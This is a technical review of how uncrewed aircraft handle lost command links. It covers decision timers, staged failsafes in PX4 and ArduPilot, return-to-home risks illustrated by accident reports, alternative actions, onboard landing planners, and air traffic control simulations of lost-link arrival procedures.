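The international standard's effective date is unclear. Its cover gives 26 November 2026, but Diotalevi (2024), in *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, told the international federation of air traffic controllers that ICAO had postponed its standards for these aircraft to November 2028, partly because procedures for the command link were unclear. Fiji's version, CAAF's *SD-ATELCOM Vol VI* (2025), still gave November 2026. Sierra Leone copied much of the text into SLCAA's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024), which comes into force on 26 November 2026. If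 the postponement held, Sierra Leone's rule takes effect two years before the standard it is based on.

The required level of link performance was also unsettled in 2024. According to Diotalevi, an ICAO task force had agreed that continuity, availability, latency and data corruption could help define it, but had not worked out how to express the required values or match them to particular airspace.

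### Choosing the decision time

If a vehicle waits only briefly before declaring the link lost, it can start a fallback action for an outage that would soon have ended. A longer wait reduces these false alarms but leaves the vehicle unsupervised for longer when the link has failed.

The balance depends on how long outages last. Suppose they last 5 seconds on average and follow an exponential distribution, which means that an outage is equally likely to end in the next second however long it has already lasted. The share of outages longer than t seconds is then:

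> share of outages longer than t = e^(−t/5)

| Decision time | Outages that outlast it | Distance flown at 15 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 54.9% | 45 m |
| 5 seconds | 36.8% | 75 m |
| 10 seconds | 13.5% | 150 m |
| 30 seconds | 0.25% | 450 m |

Under this assumption, each additional 11.5 seconds of waiting cuts the number of false alarms tenfold. In that time, the survey drone from the earlier sections would fly about another 170 metres unsupervised.

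Waiting longer also makes an alarm more likely to be correct, meaning that the outage is permanent. If one outage in 100 is permanent, then 10,000 outages include 100 permanent ones and 9,900 temporary ones. With a decision time of 10 seconds, about 1,340 of the temporary outages also set off the alarm, so only 7% of alarms are correct. With 30 seconds, about 25 do, and 80% of alarms are correct.

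These figures depend on the assumed distribution, and real outages may not follow it. A drone that flies behind a hill, for example, stays out of contact until it comes out the other side, and if it stops there to wait, it may never regain the link. The figures also depend heavily on the average outage length. If outages averaged 5 seconds, practically none would last a minute, so a 240-second decision time would be needlessly long. If they averaged one minute, 61% would outlast 30 seconds and 1.8% would outlast 240 seconds.

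An operator needs measurements from the actual route and equipment. The log that ICAO requires could supply some of them. It must record every lost link and every interruption that starts the decision time, along with the aircraft's position, the time and, where practicable, the probable cause.

The choice also affects air traffic controllers, who have to work around each aircraft that declares a lost link. In *Impact of the Frequency of Lost Links on Air Traffic Controllers’ Performance*, Strybel, Battiste and colleagues (2019) used a short and a long message expiry time to vary the number of lost links in a simulation and study how this affects controllers' work and their acceptance of uncrewed aircraft.

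### Short and long timers

A designer can ease the trade-off by splitting the response into stages. The first stage starts quickly but does little harm if the alarm is false, and the more disruptive action follows only if the outage continues.

*Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, from the documentation for another open-source autopilot, PX4, explains why the first timer must be short when a pilot is flying by hand. Until that timer runs out, the drone keeps following the last position of the control sticks. By default, it then holds its position until a second, separately adjustable timer runs out, before taking the action the user has chosen, such as returning or landing. The documentation suggests a longer hold for long-range flights so that brief dropouts don't trigger this action immediately.

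| System | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| PX4, manual control | Hold position after a short timer set by the user | Return, land or take another chosen action after the hold period |
| ArduPilot, fixed-wing drone | Circle after the short timeout, by default | Return to the launch point after the long timeout, by default |
| Fly0 | Hover when the last valid guidance is 4 seconds old | Return or land after 10 seconds without service |

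Circling substitutes for hovering, and according to ArduPilot, it may also help the aircraft pick up the signal again by changing its orientation.

Both autopilots also treat the hand-held controller and the ground station as separate links. In PX4, each has its own timer, and the manual-control fallback starts only if none of the configured controllers is available. ArduPilot users can set the aircraft to ignore the loss of the hand-held controller when the ground station's radio has a longer range. Otherwise, the drone might turn back while its operator still has a working link.

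In Fly0, Xu and colleagues found that 61% of collisions and near misses in flights with an outage happened when the guidance was more than 4 seconds old. This may be only weak support for a four-second limit, because six seconds of a ten-second outage come after the four-second mark, so events spread evenly over the outage would give about 60% anyway. The drone should have been hovering after four seconds, which suggests that hovering did not remove the danger, although pilot takeovers may account for some of the events.

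Jung and Nag report nine requirements from NASA's work on small-drone traffic, four of which deal with lost communication. The operator must be able to detect the loss and must define the response in advance. The operator should also tell the traffic service, which coordinates flights in the area, about the detection method and the planned response. Four matching requirements cover poor navigation, and the ninth requires operators to collect data when something goes wrong.

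In the trials, when a link failed, the operator told a flight director, who informed the traffic service. Operators submitted 116 reports of abnormal situations, some of them scripted, but only 33 of these situations activated a contingency plan in the traffic system. Jung and Nag recommend a standard test so that the traffic service can detect a lost link and activate the right plan without waiting for a person to report it.

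The proposed test checks each direction of the link separately. The drone sends flight data and expects acknowledgements. It also expects regular commands, including empty ones when nothing needs to change. If either the acknowledgements or the commands stop for longer than an agreed time, the drone treats the link as lost and begins its planned response. After that, a separate limit, called a timeout, sets how long the loss can continue before the drone must land. In the trials, the timeout was 30 seconds for flight data and 300 seconds for commands.

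Acknowledgements and commands both travel over the uplink, so a complete uplink failure stops both, and the 30-second limit runs out first. The 300-second limit therefore seems to matter only if acknowledgements still arrive but commands don't, perhaps because the operator has lost contact with the traffic service that prompts the commands.

Spacecraft use a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If the timer runs out, the software treats the receiver as unreliable and may switch to backup radio equipment, put the spacecraft into a protective state, or both. Without the timer, a receiver fault could end the mission, because nobody can reach the spacecraft to repair it.

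A command-loss timer must be set longer than the longest planned gap between commands. It runs out whether the receiver has broken or the ground team has sent nothing, so the team must send a command before then even if it has nothing to change. The empty commands in the NASA scheme serve the same purpose.

### Handing authority back

When the link returns at T2, the pilot may not be ready to take over. The aircraft has moved, and controllers may have rerouted other traffic around its expected path. Sakakeeny and colleagues describe the pilot and controllers using the time between T2 and T3 to agree on how the aircraft will rejoin its planned route or take another. ICAO requires the pilot to take some action before the system leaves the lost-link state. Equipment must also signal to the aircraft and the pilot that the link is back.

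Jung and Nag recommend that small drones automatically resume operation once communication returns. That is convenient after a short dropout, but it can cause a loop at the edge of radio range. The drone flies out, loses the link and turns for home. After a few hundred metres it regains the link, resumes its mission and flies out until it loses the link again. Unless another rule prevents it, this could continue until the battery runs low. Someone with a jammer could also cause the loop deliberately.

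ArduPilot prevents the loop by treating short and long losses differently. If the signal returns during the short stage, the drone resumes what it was doing. Once the long stage begins, the drone keeps flying home even if the signal returns, until the pilot selects another flight mode. PX4 has a similar rule for some satellite-positioning failures. If the fault clears while the drone is holding, the mission resumes, but a return or landing already under way continues.

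Another option is to require a period of stable contact before the drone resumes its mission. If a link repeatedly works for 10 seconds and fails for 15, a drone with a 10-second decision time and automatic recovery would start its fallback action every 25 seconds and abandon it 5 seconds later. If the drone needed 15 seconds of unbroken contact before resuming, it would stay in the fallback action. However, this wait could delay an operator who has a good reason to take over immediately. One solution is to let a deliberate command take effect at once and apply the waiting period only to automatic recovery. A limit on the number of dropouts, such as the limit of three in *DesCert*, also ends the switching.

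With ArduPilot, if the pilot moves the flight-mode switch while the link is down, the drone enters the newly selected mode when the signal returns. This can surprise a pilot who tried several settings to regain control and does not remember which one came last. With PX4, moving the control sticks during the hold period does not end the hold, and the pilot usually has to select a new flight mode to take over.

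## Returning to base, step by step, and the alternatives

Once the decision time and any holding period have run out, many small drones climb, fly back to a stored point and land there. Autopilot manuals call this sequence return to home or return to launch. Each step depends on a condition that the operator can no longer correct.

### The return manoeuvre

The first step is to record the home position, which the autopilot does before takeoff. In ArduPilot's *RTL Mode*, home is where the crew armed the motors, and landing and arming again resets it. The autopilot needs a satellite fix to record this position. If the first fix arrives in mid-air, home becomes wherever the drone is at that moment, which for the survey drone could be over the village.

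A drone that never gets a position fix has no home point to return to. The AAIB, the UK's air accident investigation branch, describes a police search flight near Henley-on-Thames in April 2021 that took off without a fix. When the pilot tried to call the drone back, the return function had no destination. The drone lost its connection, drifted in the wind and landed automatically. It was found undamaged the next day, about 5 km away.

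Next, the drone climbs to clear obstacles. The default height is 60 metres in PX4's *Return Mode (Generic Vehicle)* and 15 metres in ArduPilot. Fifteen metres clears a two-storey house but not a tall tree, so the operator has to adjust the height to suit the site. Both autopilots can reduce the climb close to home. By default, ArduPilot limits the height to three times the distance from home, so a drone 2 metres away need not climb above 6 metres.

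The climb is safe only if nothing is overhead. CHIRP's *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 14* (2025), from a UK confidential reporting programme, mentions a drone that climbed into power lines after what looked like an automatic return. The height can also be wrong because ArduPilot measures it mainly by air pressure. Near sea level, a drop of 1 hectopascal looks like a climb of about 8 metres. If the pressure fell by 2 hectopascals during a long flight, the drone would fly about 16 metres too low, which is more than the default return height.

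The autopilot then picks a destination and a path. PX4 offers seven methods for this. In some, the vehicle flies to home or a rally point, whichever is nearest. Rally points are landing places the operator stored in advance. In others, the vehicle follows the planned mission forwards to its landing or backwards to its start.

ArduPilot flies straight home, even across a geofence, unless the user switches on path planning. The newest versions of PX4 plan the shortest route around fences for most return methods, but not for those that follow the mission. If PX4 finds no such route, perhaps because the fence has too many corners for its planner, it flies straight to the destination. The action set for crossing the fence still applies. If an operator has fenced off a village and set that action to "terminate", the drone could head for home, reach the edge of the village and shut itself down there.

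A drone needs to know its position to return to base. Farrier writes in *Unmanned Aircraft System Accidents* that for most uncrewed aircraft, the automatic response to a lost link is "utterly dependent" on satellite positioning. In an AAIB case from Wallsend in December 2019, an error involving the satellite receiver and compass put a survey drone into a mode that required manual control. The return function did not respond, and the drone drifted behind trees and hit the roof of a house. If a drone running PX4 loses its position in automatic flight, it first tries to return. It lands instead if it has only a local position estimate, and descends if it has no position estimate at all.

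At the destination, a PX4 multirotor descends to 30 metres and then lands without waiting. A fixed-wing drone with no programmed landing circles at that height by default so that its pilot can land it by hand. The pilot can't do that while the link is down, so the aircraft keeps circling until contact returns or another rule, such as the one for a low battery, takes effect. The standard sequence doesn't check the landing spot, so a multirotor would need extra sensors and software to avoid a tractor parked there since takeoff.

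Sometimes the return does not happen at all. Farrier calls an aircraft a "flyaway" when its pilot does not control it and it does not follow its lost-link instructions. AAIB records for October and November 2024 each include a drone that lost its link and did not carry out its programmed return, the first in Wiltshire and the second, a fixed-wing drone, on the Isle of Man. Both are short entries without a full investigation, and they do not establish why the returns failed.

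### The energy condition

A drone can get home only if the trip uses no more energy than it can spare:

> power × distance ÷ (airspeed − headwind) ≤ energy left − reserve

Suppose the survey drone draws 400 watts at an airspeed of 15 metres per second. In still air, the 3 km flight home takes 200 seconds and uses 22 watt-hours (Wh). A headwind of 8 metres per second cuts the drone's ground speed to 7 metres per second, so the flight takes 429 seconds and uses 48 Wh.

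With 40 Wh left and a reserve of 10 Wh, the drone can use 30 Wh to return to base. That is enough in still air but not in the wind. If it set off anyway and used the reserve as well, the battery would be empty after 2.5 km, about 500 metres short of base. In this wind, a drone with 40 Wh left should turn back no more than about 1.9 km from base to keep its reserve.

A drone that had flown straight out could have gone slightly further, to about 2.1 km, because it would have had more than 40 Wh left at that point. But the energy used on the way out is a poor guide to the energy needed to return. With the wind behind it, the drone reaches the 3 km mark in 130 seconds and uses only 14 Wh, less than a third of what it needs to get back.

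Flying faster can help. If the drone could reach 20 metres per second at 500 watts, the return would use 35 Wh instead of 48, though that is still too much here. The formula leaves out the energy used to climb and land, and the wind is often stronger at the return height than near the ground.

A simple low-battery rule fires at the same percentage whether the drone is 100 metres from home or 3 km away. PX4 also has a distance-aware rule, which compares the flight time left in the battery with the time needed to get home, including climb, descent, landing and a margin. Pilots of crewed aircraft call the point where the two meet "bingo fuel". For a battery that PX4 measures itself, PX4 can estimate the remaining flight time only if the user has entered the battery's capacity, which is unset by default. Without that estimate, the distance-aware rule never fires, and PX4 gives no warning that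 it is inactive.

A drone cannot return to base against a headwind that equals or exceeds its airspeed, however large its battery. The AAIB's *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022) describes a case of this over Poole in November 2020.

### Returns that went wrong

The Poole drone was a police quadcopter with two batteries, one of which lost its connection 24 seconds after take-off. In response, the software limited the drone's tilt, apparently to 15 degrees instead of 25, which also limited its speed. The user manual did not mention this limit, and the crew did not know about it. When the wind passed the manufacturer's maximum of 12 metres per second, the controller displayed only a message to fly with caution.

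About six and a half minutes into the flight, the drone recorded a wind of 33 miles per hour and was drifting backwards at 7 miles per hour, so its airspeed was about 26. Return mode engaged at seven minutes, when the drone was 633 metres from the pilot, but it kept drifting. The link failed 88 seconds later, at 806 metres. The drone's lost-link rule was to return home, which it was already trying and failing to do. When the battery ran low, the drone started to land, hit the wall of a house and came to rest on a first-floor balcony. People were walking on a path about 30 metres away.

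Software could have detected the failure by checking whether the distance to home was shrinking. It is less clear what the drone should have done next, because landing sooner would still have put it down in a city. But it would have had enough energy left to reach a chosen landing spot.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Loss of control involving remotely piloted aircraft Pulse Aerospace Vapor 55* (2017) describes a return to the wrong place. In September 2016, a pilot was preparing to test a 25 kg uncrewed helicopter at a beach in Ballina, New South Wales. The pilot loaded a picture of the map into the ground station and entered coordinates for two reference points so that the software could calculate every other position on it. The pilot entered one latitude as north, the software's default, instead of south. As a result, when the pilot placed the home icon on the picture of the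 beach, the software stored a point in the Coral Sea, about 1,200 km away.

The pilot was flying by hand, so nothing seemed wrong at first. After about seven minutes, the link failed and the helicopter headed for its stored home position. Searchers never found it. The ATSB gives the delay before it headed home as 30 seconds in its account of the flight but 2 seconds in its description of the system's settings.

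The manufacturer's pre-flight procedure required crews to verify the lost-link home point but, according to the operator, did not explain how. Applying the energy condition would have revealed the mistake, because the helicopter could stay in the air for at most an hour and would have had to fly at 1,200 km per hour to reach the home point. Even a crude check that rejected any home point more than a few kilometres from the take-off point would have prevented the flight.

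The third case, in the AAIB's *Aeryon Skyranger R60, SR9112798* (2019), happened at night in Brixton, London, in January 2018. At a height of about 50 metres, a quadcopter met winds above its limit and began to drift. The pilot selected neither of the two options on the controller, "Home and Land" or "Ignore", so the drone started an automatic return. A software flaw then made it land where it was. The link failed during the descent, probably because a five-storey building blocked the signal. The drone hit the top of a tree and fell to the ground about 30 metres from its take-off point. The AAIB thought the wind would have made the return difficult even without the flaw.

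These cases cannot show how often returns fail, because a drone that comes home normally leaves no accident report. DJI, which made the Poole drone, told the AAIB that it estimates tens of millions of drone flights a year. Even crews that run checks can miss a false assumption. Both British crews had looked at wind forecasts, but the wind was stronger than forecast. The Australian pilot reported that two people had checked every waypoint.

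### When another action is better

Returning to base has to be compared with the drone's other options from the same place. The table assumes that the survey drone is 3 km from base, can use 30 Wh, and draws 400 watts whatever it does. It also assumes that any wind blows from the base towards the fields.

| Option | Energy in still air | Energy in an 8 m/s wind |
|---|---|---|
| Return 3 km to base | 22 Wh | 48 Wh |
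| Continue 4 km to a site beyond the fields | 30 Wh | 19 Wh |
| Fly 1 km across the wind to an alternate site | 7 Wh | 9 Wh |
| Hold for one minute | 7 Wh | 7 Wh |
| Land at once from 100 metres, descending at 2 m/s | 6 Wh | 6 Wh |

**Holding** makes sense if the link is likely to come back soon and the drone has energy to spare. The survey drone could wait about 70 seconds in still air and still get home with its reserve, but in the wind it has no time to wait.

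Larger aircraft with more endurance benefit more. *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2, G-TEKV* (AAIB, 2023) describes an aircraft that lost its satellite link while supporting UK Border Force over the English Channel. The AAIB attributed the loss to an antenna fault. The aircraft's software called its response "return to home", but the planned route kept it inside the airspace reserved for the flight, where it entered a holding pattern. About two minutes after the dropout, a backup satellite channel came online and the crew regained control.

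The AAIB (2025) describes a similar aircraft that was near Lydd in February 2025 when its ground station lost power. The aircraft circled until the crew got emergency communications working and could fly it back. Its transponder kept it visible to air traffic control throughout. Returning would have gained little in either case, because the fault was in the communications equipment and the aircraft could keep flying.

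**Continuing** can be better than returning when the mission already ends in a suitable landing. An operator has usually planned and checked the rest of the route, whereas a straight line home may cross ground that nobody considered. Wind can also make a longer trip take less energy. In the table, reaching the site 4 km downwind takes less than half the energy of reaching the base 3 km upwind. For the drone in an earlier section, continuing also means the defibrillator can still be delivered.

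**An alternate site** is useful when home is too far away or no longer suitable, but somebody has to choose it before take-off. The selection rule also matters. PX4's battery-aware return first tests whether the drone can reach home. If not, it looks for a rally point, but accepts one only if it is closer than home. If the downwind site were the survey drone's only rally point, PX4 would reject it for being no closer than home, even though the drone could reach it, and send the drone towards a base it could not reach.

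**Landing at once** is often the best choice when the drone is short of energy or losing track of its position, as long as the ground below is likely to be empty. This probably applies to the survey drone in the wind, because it is over crops and its route home crosses a village, though the operator may have to collect a damaged drone from a field. Landing without knowing what is below would be much harder to justify over a city centre.

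An automatic landing can also surprise the crew. The October 2024 AAIB records include a drone whose low-voltage emergency landing began with a climb to 15 metres. The procedure started just as the pilot was landing the drone manually. The pilot, not expecting the climb, cut the motors, and the drone fell about 6 metres.

**Cutting power** is the last resort, appropriate when the aircraft might otherwise leave the area the operator has kept clear of people. In December 2025, a fixed-wing test aircraft over Salisbury Plain lost command and control and breached its geofence because of a navigation fault. According to the AAIB, the team confirmed that the aircraft was over a safe area and then ended the flight, presumably through a separate channel.

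A drone that cuts its own motors cannot wait for that confirmation. The AAIB reports that at a 540-drone light show in Durham in March 2025, faulty position estimates caused one drone to climb out of its geofence to 196 metres. Its motors cut out automatically, and it landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the cleared area, which extended 60 metres from the display, far less than the height from which the drone fell.

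The switch may also fail. Urban Air Mobility News quotes an AAIB report on an Alauda Racing demonstration drone whose "kill switch" had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where flights wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran out, it fell about 40 metres from occupied houses.

PX4 orders its failsafe actions by how drastically they interrupt the flight, from a warning through hold, return and land to stopping the motors. How dangerous each action is depends on where the drone is when the action is triggered, so actions later in the list are not always more dangerous.

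### Planning a landing during the flight

An onboard planner can choose the landing site and path when the emergency happens, using the aircraft's actual position and height. Tekaslan and Atkins (2026), in *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, developed one for aircraft that have lost performance and tested it in simulations of a Cessna 182 with a failed engine near Washington, D.C. Unlike a lost link, an engine failure forces the aircraft to land soon, but the planner makes the same decisions an uncrewed aircraft would have to make without its operator.

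It first scores each airport. Reachability, measured by how much height the aircraft has for the distance it must cover, has a weight of 0.5. Avoiding commercial traffic and avoiding military airfields have a weight of 0.15 each, a headwind on the runway 0.1 and runway size 0.05. Suppose a large commercial airport has the best value for reachability, wind and runway size. It scores 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.80, losing only the points for avoiding commercial traffic. A small civilian field with the same wind and half the runway score gets 0.425 plus its reachability points, so it scores higher only if its reachability is more than 75% of the large airport's.

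The planner then looks for a path that avoids other aircraft. Tekaslan and Atkins divided the airspace into 9,000 cells and counted the recorded flight positions in each. The recordings covered Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025, up to that evening's fatal collision between an airliner and a helicopter. Only 9.3% of the cells contained any traffic. They took helicopter routes and no-fly zones from aviation charts. The penalty for approaching a route or zone rises from zero at a set distance to its maximum inside it.

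The airspace risk of a path is the time it spends in these places, weighted by their risk:

> risk per second = 0.5 × traffic + 0.25 × closeness to helicopter routes + 0.25 × closeness to no-fly zones

Each term runs from 0 to 1. A minute in the busiest cell, away from helicopter routes and no-fly zones, therefore counts as 30 seconds, and a minute inside a no-fly zone with no recorded traffic counts as 15 seconds. The formula only adds a penalty for no-fly zones, so the planner can still route through one if the alternatives are worse. An operator whose policy is never to enter them would need a separate hard limit.

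To find the path, the planner builds a tree of manoeuvres the gliding aircraft could fly. It expands the most promising branches first, based on the risk so far and estimates of what lies ahead, including the traffic in a cone in front of the aircraft and the population below. The population estimate affects the search only when airspace risk is negligible, so the method prioritises avoiding other aircraft over avoiding people on the ground.

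The search may not find the best path. A version guaranteed to find it took minutes, which is too slow for a glider losing height. The faster version averaged 2.9 seconds on a laptop when it considered airspace risk alone, and an aircraft gliding at 40 metres per second covers about 116 metres in that time. Tekaslan and Atkins compared its paths with the lowest-risk Dubins paths, which are made up of simple turns and straight lines. Their planner's paths had lower combined risk, and the planner can use the Dubins path when that is better.

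These results depend on generous assumptions: the aircraft can always reach at least one site, the wind is steady and known, and the traffic map comes from past flights. Tekaslan and Atkins leave live traffic updates to future work. They also describe a mode in which the planner offers two paths to a pilot on board or an operator on the ground, but an uncrewed aircraft that has lost its link would have to choose for itself.

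Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel (2026), in *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management*, argue that medium and large cargo drones need software to decide both whether to end a mission and where to land. A landing planner makes only the second decision. They derive their requirements from three missions: carrying parts to an offshore wind farm, flying cargo between regional airports, and delivering aid after a disaster.

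Which fallback actions are acceptable depends on the mission. At the wind farm, an existing concept allows the drone to return home or, as a last resort, to crash deliberately into the sea to protect workers and turbines. An aid drone cannot rely on a deliberate crash, because there may be no known safe place for it to crash and it may be needed for further deliveries. A cargo drone flying between airports has a designated alternate landing site, but a road accident below its route might bring in rescue helicopters and close the route ahead.

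Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that the software must respond to three kinds of change:

- Changes in the surroundings, such as bad weather, other aircraft or a new no-fly zone.
- Changes in the drone itself, including a lost link, a failing engine or a stuck payload.
- A goal that becomes unavailable, such as a blocked airport or people standing in the drop zone.

For each kind, they require both a tactical and a strategic response. The tactical response deals with the immediate danger, for example by flying around a storm. The strategic response reconsiders the mission, and may drop a delivery, reorder deliveries or abandon the flight. They describe today's preset procedures as purely tactical. A return-to-base rule, for instance, is the same whether the drone has one delivery left or five.

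Under this proposal, the drone would generate several plans and rank them by expected mission success and its own chance of survival. If two plans achieve every goal, the one with more reachable landing sites would rank higher. The proposal is a set of requirements and a research plan based on partly fictional missions. The complete system has yet to be built and flown.

In their view, losing the link to the operator should not be critical for a highly autonomous drone. But the drone would still need a constant connection to outside services for information such as weather and airspace closures, unless its own sensors can replace those services. Interference or a power cut could break both connections at once, and the drone would then be planning with old information.

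## Fallbacks that air traffic control can predict

Controllers keep aircraft apart by instructing pilots. When a large uncrewed aircraft loses its link in busy airspace, its pilot can no longer carry out their instructions, so controllers have to move the other aircraft around it. The remote pilot usually talks to controllers over the same link, so the failure can also cut off voice contact.

Sakakeeny and colleagues at NASA name three requirements for a lost-link procedure. It should be predictable, so that controllers can see conflicts coming and clear a path. It should be robust, so that it works in many situations without prescribing too much. It should also be survivable, so that the aircraft lands safely even if something unexpected happens, such as a change in the weather. These requirements can conflict. An aircraft that may leave its route to avoid a storm is more likely to survive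 but harder to predict.

When controllers don't know what an aircraft will do next, they give it more room. Dean, Lubkowski and colleagues (2012), in *Unmanned Aircraft System Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, assumed after interviews that a prudent controller would keep other traffic 15 nautical miles (28 km) away instead of the usual 5, which closes off nine times the area. In a simulation with four aircraft on converging paths, the software could separate them at 5 miles but not at 15 miles with twice the vertical spacing. The researchers also hoped to estimate workload by counting manoeuvres, but the count was hard to interpret because the software moved many aircraft slightly, while a person would move as few as possible.

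For controllers, knowing what an aircraft will do may matter more than which procedure it follows. Access 5's *Preliminary Airspace Operations Simulations Findings Report* (2005) describes how supervisors from the Cleveland control centre handled simulated emergencies above 43,000 feet. They generally had no preference among the procedures as long as they knew what the aircraft would do. However, they objected to an aircraft turning back against busy traffic, particularly if it then circled at a busy junction. They also didn't want it to continue a task such as sampling ozone in a grid, because the lost link might be the first of several failures. The findings are preliminary because only three supervisors took part and separating traffic was not part of their daily work.

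### The standard arrival procedure

In 2023, the American standards body RTCA published DO-400, a guide to lost-link procedures for US airspace. It covers eight phases from preflight to post-flight and lists actions for the aircraft, the remote pilot and the controllers. It builds partly on the 2020 ICAO working paper from an earlier section, which adapted the radio-failure procedures that controllers already know from crewed aircraft.

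As Sakakeeny and colleagues describe it, an aircraft arriving from another airport does the following:

1. When the decision time runs out, it sets its transponder to 7400.
2. It continues to the end of its last clearance, meaning the last part of the route that controllers approved.
3. If it is on a standard arrival route, a published path towards the airport, it completes that route and then flies to the start of the approach named in its flight plan. If it is not on such a route, it flies straight to the start of the approach.
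4. It flies the published approach to the runway and lands.

The third step covers the gap that many arrival routes leave before the start of an approach. Controllers normally guide each aircraft across this gap by voice, with a series of headings. An aircraft without a link cannot receive them, so the procedure must specify the path in advance. A straight line is easy to predict, but it may cross the busiest airspace in the region. ICAO's version is similar but includes a holding pattern. The ICAO paper acknowledges that some airspace may be too crowded or complex for the default and need its own procedure.

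The second step can also go wrong. Access 5 points out that a pilot normally acknowledges an instruction before entering it. If the link fails between those two actions, the controller has heard the pilot accept an instruction that the aircraft never received, and the aircraft follows an older clearance than the controller expects.

### Nine routes into Fort Worth

In 2024, Sakakeeny and colleagues tested the arrival procedure in a simulation of Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas. Alliance is a busy cargo airport close to Dallas-Fort Worth International, one of the busiest airports in the world. The simulation replayed about 4,700 flights recorded on the morning of 18 January 2022 and added simulated uncrewed aircraft. Each was a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, the most common aircraft in US regional air cargo, cruising at 160 knots.

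The aircraft came from four cities. For each city, one route followed the original flight plan and another followed the lost-link procedure, assuming the aircraft had not yet joined a standard arrival route. A ninth route took the flight from Shreveport, Louisiana, around the busy airspace instead of through it. Eleven aircraft flew each route at ten-minute intervals, for a total of 99 flights.

Sakakeeny and colleagues counted how many other aircraft each flight lost separation with, meaning the two aircraft came within 1,000 feet vertically and 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) horizontally. They also did the count using 3 nautical miles (5.6 km). The table gives the median count for each route, with the 5-mile figure first.

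| Flight from | Original flight plan | Lost-link procedure | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lubbock | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 | – |
| Austin | 6 / 2 | 4 / 3 | – |
| Little Rock | 6 / 3 | 4 / 3 | – |
| Shreveport | 7 / 5 | 8 / 6 | 4 / 3 |

The study's normal separation standard was 3 miles within 30 nautical miles of the arrival airport and 5 miles elsewhere, so the relevant count for each route lies between the 3-mile and 5-mile counts.

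From Lubbock, the original route already passed through the start of the approach, so the two routes were identical. From Austin and Little Rock, the lost-link procedure kept the aircraft largely outside the busy airspace. That reduced the count at 5 miles, but at 3 miles the count was unchanged for Little Rock and slightly higher for Austin. From Shreveport, the straight line to the start of the approach passed over Dallas-Fort Worth International. The aircraft typically spent 29 minutes within 30 nautical miles of that airport, compared with less than 7 on the detour.

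The Shreveport result is a good argument against relying on one default rule. The straight route was simple to predict, but controllers would have had to move about twice as many aircraft as on the detour. The detour is also easy to predict if controllers know it beforehand. Its main drawback is the extra distance, which the aircraft must carry enough fuel to cover.

Individual flights varied widely around the medians. In the most extreme case, flights on the same route lost separation with anywhere from zero to eight aircraft, depending on when they flew. Counts were loosely associated with more time near the airports, but longer flights did not have higher counts overall. Flights also sometimes lost separation in quieter airspace. One Shreveport flight did so with four aircraft before it came within 30 nautical miles of its destination.

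These counts are a rough guide to workload. The recorded aircraft could not react, so each loss of separation is an encounter that a controller or pilot would have had to resolve. The simulation covered one morning with little stormy weather, one type of uncrewed aircraft and one airport at its busiest time. The link never came back, and the aircraft never entered ICAO's holding pattern.

Landing equipment can also restrict the choice of runway. No landing system had yet been certified for routine uncrewed use, but Sakakeeny and colleagues assumed that the aircraft would need the most precise category of instrument landing system, because nobody would be on board to see the runway. Alliance has this at only one end of one runway, so all nine routes ended there. If the wind required other traffic to land from the opposite direction, an aircraft that depended on this equipment would have to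 land against the flow.

Sakakeeny and colleagues want future measures to account for where traffic is and where it is likely to appear. Related NASA projects were already mapping and forecasting flights under visual rules. The researchers also call for more simulations, some with human controllers, to determine how much a lost link should affect ordinary flight planning. Uncrewed aircraft might fly much like crewed ones if lost links are rare enough, but operators might have to use quieter routes from the start or buy more reliable links if a single event is too disruptive.

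### What controllers found difficult

The FAA had already tested several procedures with working controllers. In the first of two studies, Thompson and colleagues had ten controllers work in pairs to handle simulated traffic around Oakland, California, with one managing arrivals and the other departures. They worked through 12 lost-link scenarios and three ordinary ones, each about 30 minutes long. The uncrewed aircraft resembled either a small jet or a single-engine turboprop, and the type made little difference.

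The researchers wrote the lost-link instructions as notes on the published arrival, departure and approach charts. Afterwards, the controllers ranked the situations from easiest (1) to hardest (7).

| Situation | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| No lost link | 1.0 |
| Arriving aircraft continues on its flight plan | 2.8 |
| Departing aircraft returns without holding | 3.5 |
| Departing aircraft makes one holding turn, then returns | 3.9 |
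| Passing aircraft diverts to another airport | 5.2 |
| Two aircraft lose their links at overlapping times | 5.4 |
| Arriving aircraft lands against the traffic | 6.2 |

In the hardest situation, the aircraft had filed a route that suited the forecast wind. After it lost its link, the wind changed and the airport reversed its landing direction, but the aircraft followed its procedure and flew the arrival stored on board. Controllers held departures on the ground to make room. On average, about 20 aircraft took off per run, compared with nearly 27 when the lost-link aircraft arrived in the same direction as the other traffic.

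A holding turn before returning was meant to give controllers more time. The team recorded five losses of separation with the turn and eight without it, too few for a statistical comparison. The controllers ranked the version with the turn as slightly harder. Thompson and colleagues would let each airport choose, provided every operator there uses the same procedure. That seems sensible, since the evidence for either version is weak.

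The diversion ranked as difficult but had little effect on the measured results. Controllers suggested a different alternate airport because Hayward was too close to Oakland and its approach paths.

All ten controllers thought published charts were a workable way to tell them about lost-link procedures. But the simulation was an easy test of the charts because the radio still worked. Controllers could ask the remote pilot what the aircraft would do, and they rarely looked at the charts. It is unclear how well they would have managed with the charts alone.

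### How much warning controllers need

Controllers first have to notice that an aircraft has lost its link. Dean and colleagues modelled this step using controller reaction times from an earlier MITRE experiment. They fitted a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve often used for waiting times, which gives:

> share of controllers who have not noticed after t seconds = e^(−((t − 3) ÷ 56.7)^1.14)

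In 200,000 trials, an aircraft made its first manoeuvre three minutes after signalling the lost link. Controllers noticed the signal after 57 seconds on average, and 2.6% had not noticed it by the time the aircraft turned. The same formula gives the result for other delays.

| Time before the first manoeuvre | Controllers who have not noticed |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 37% |
| 2 minutes | 10% |
| 3 minutes | 2.6% |
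| 4 minutes | 0.6% |

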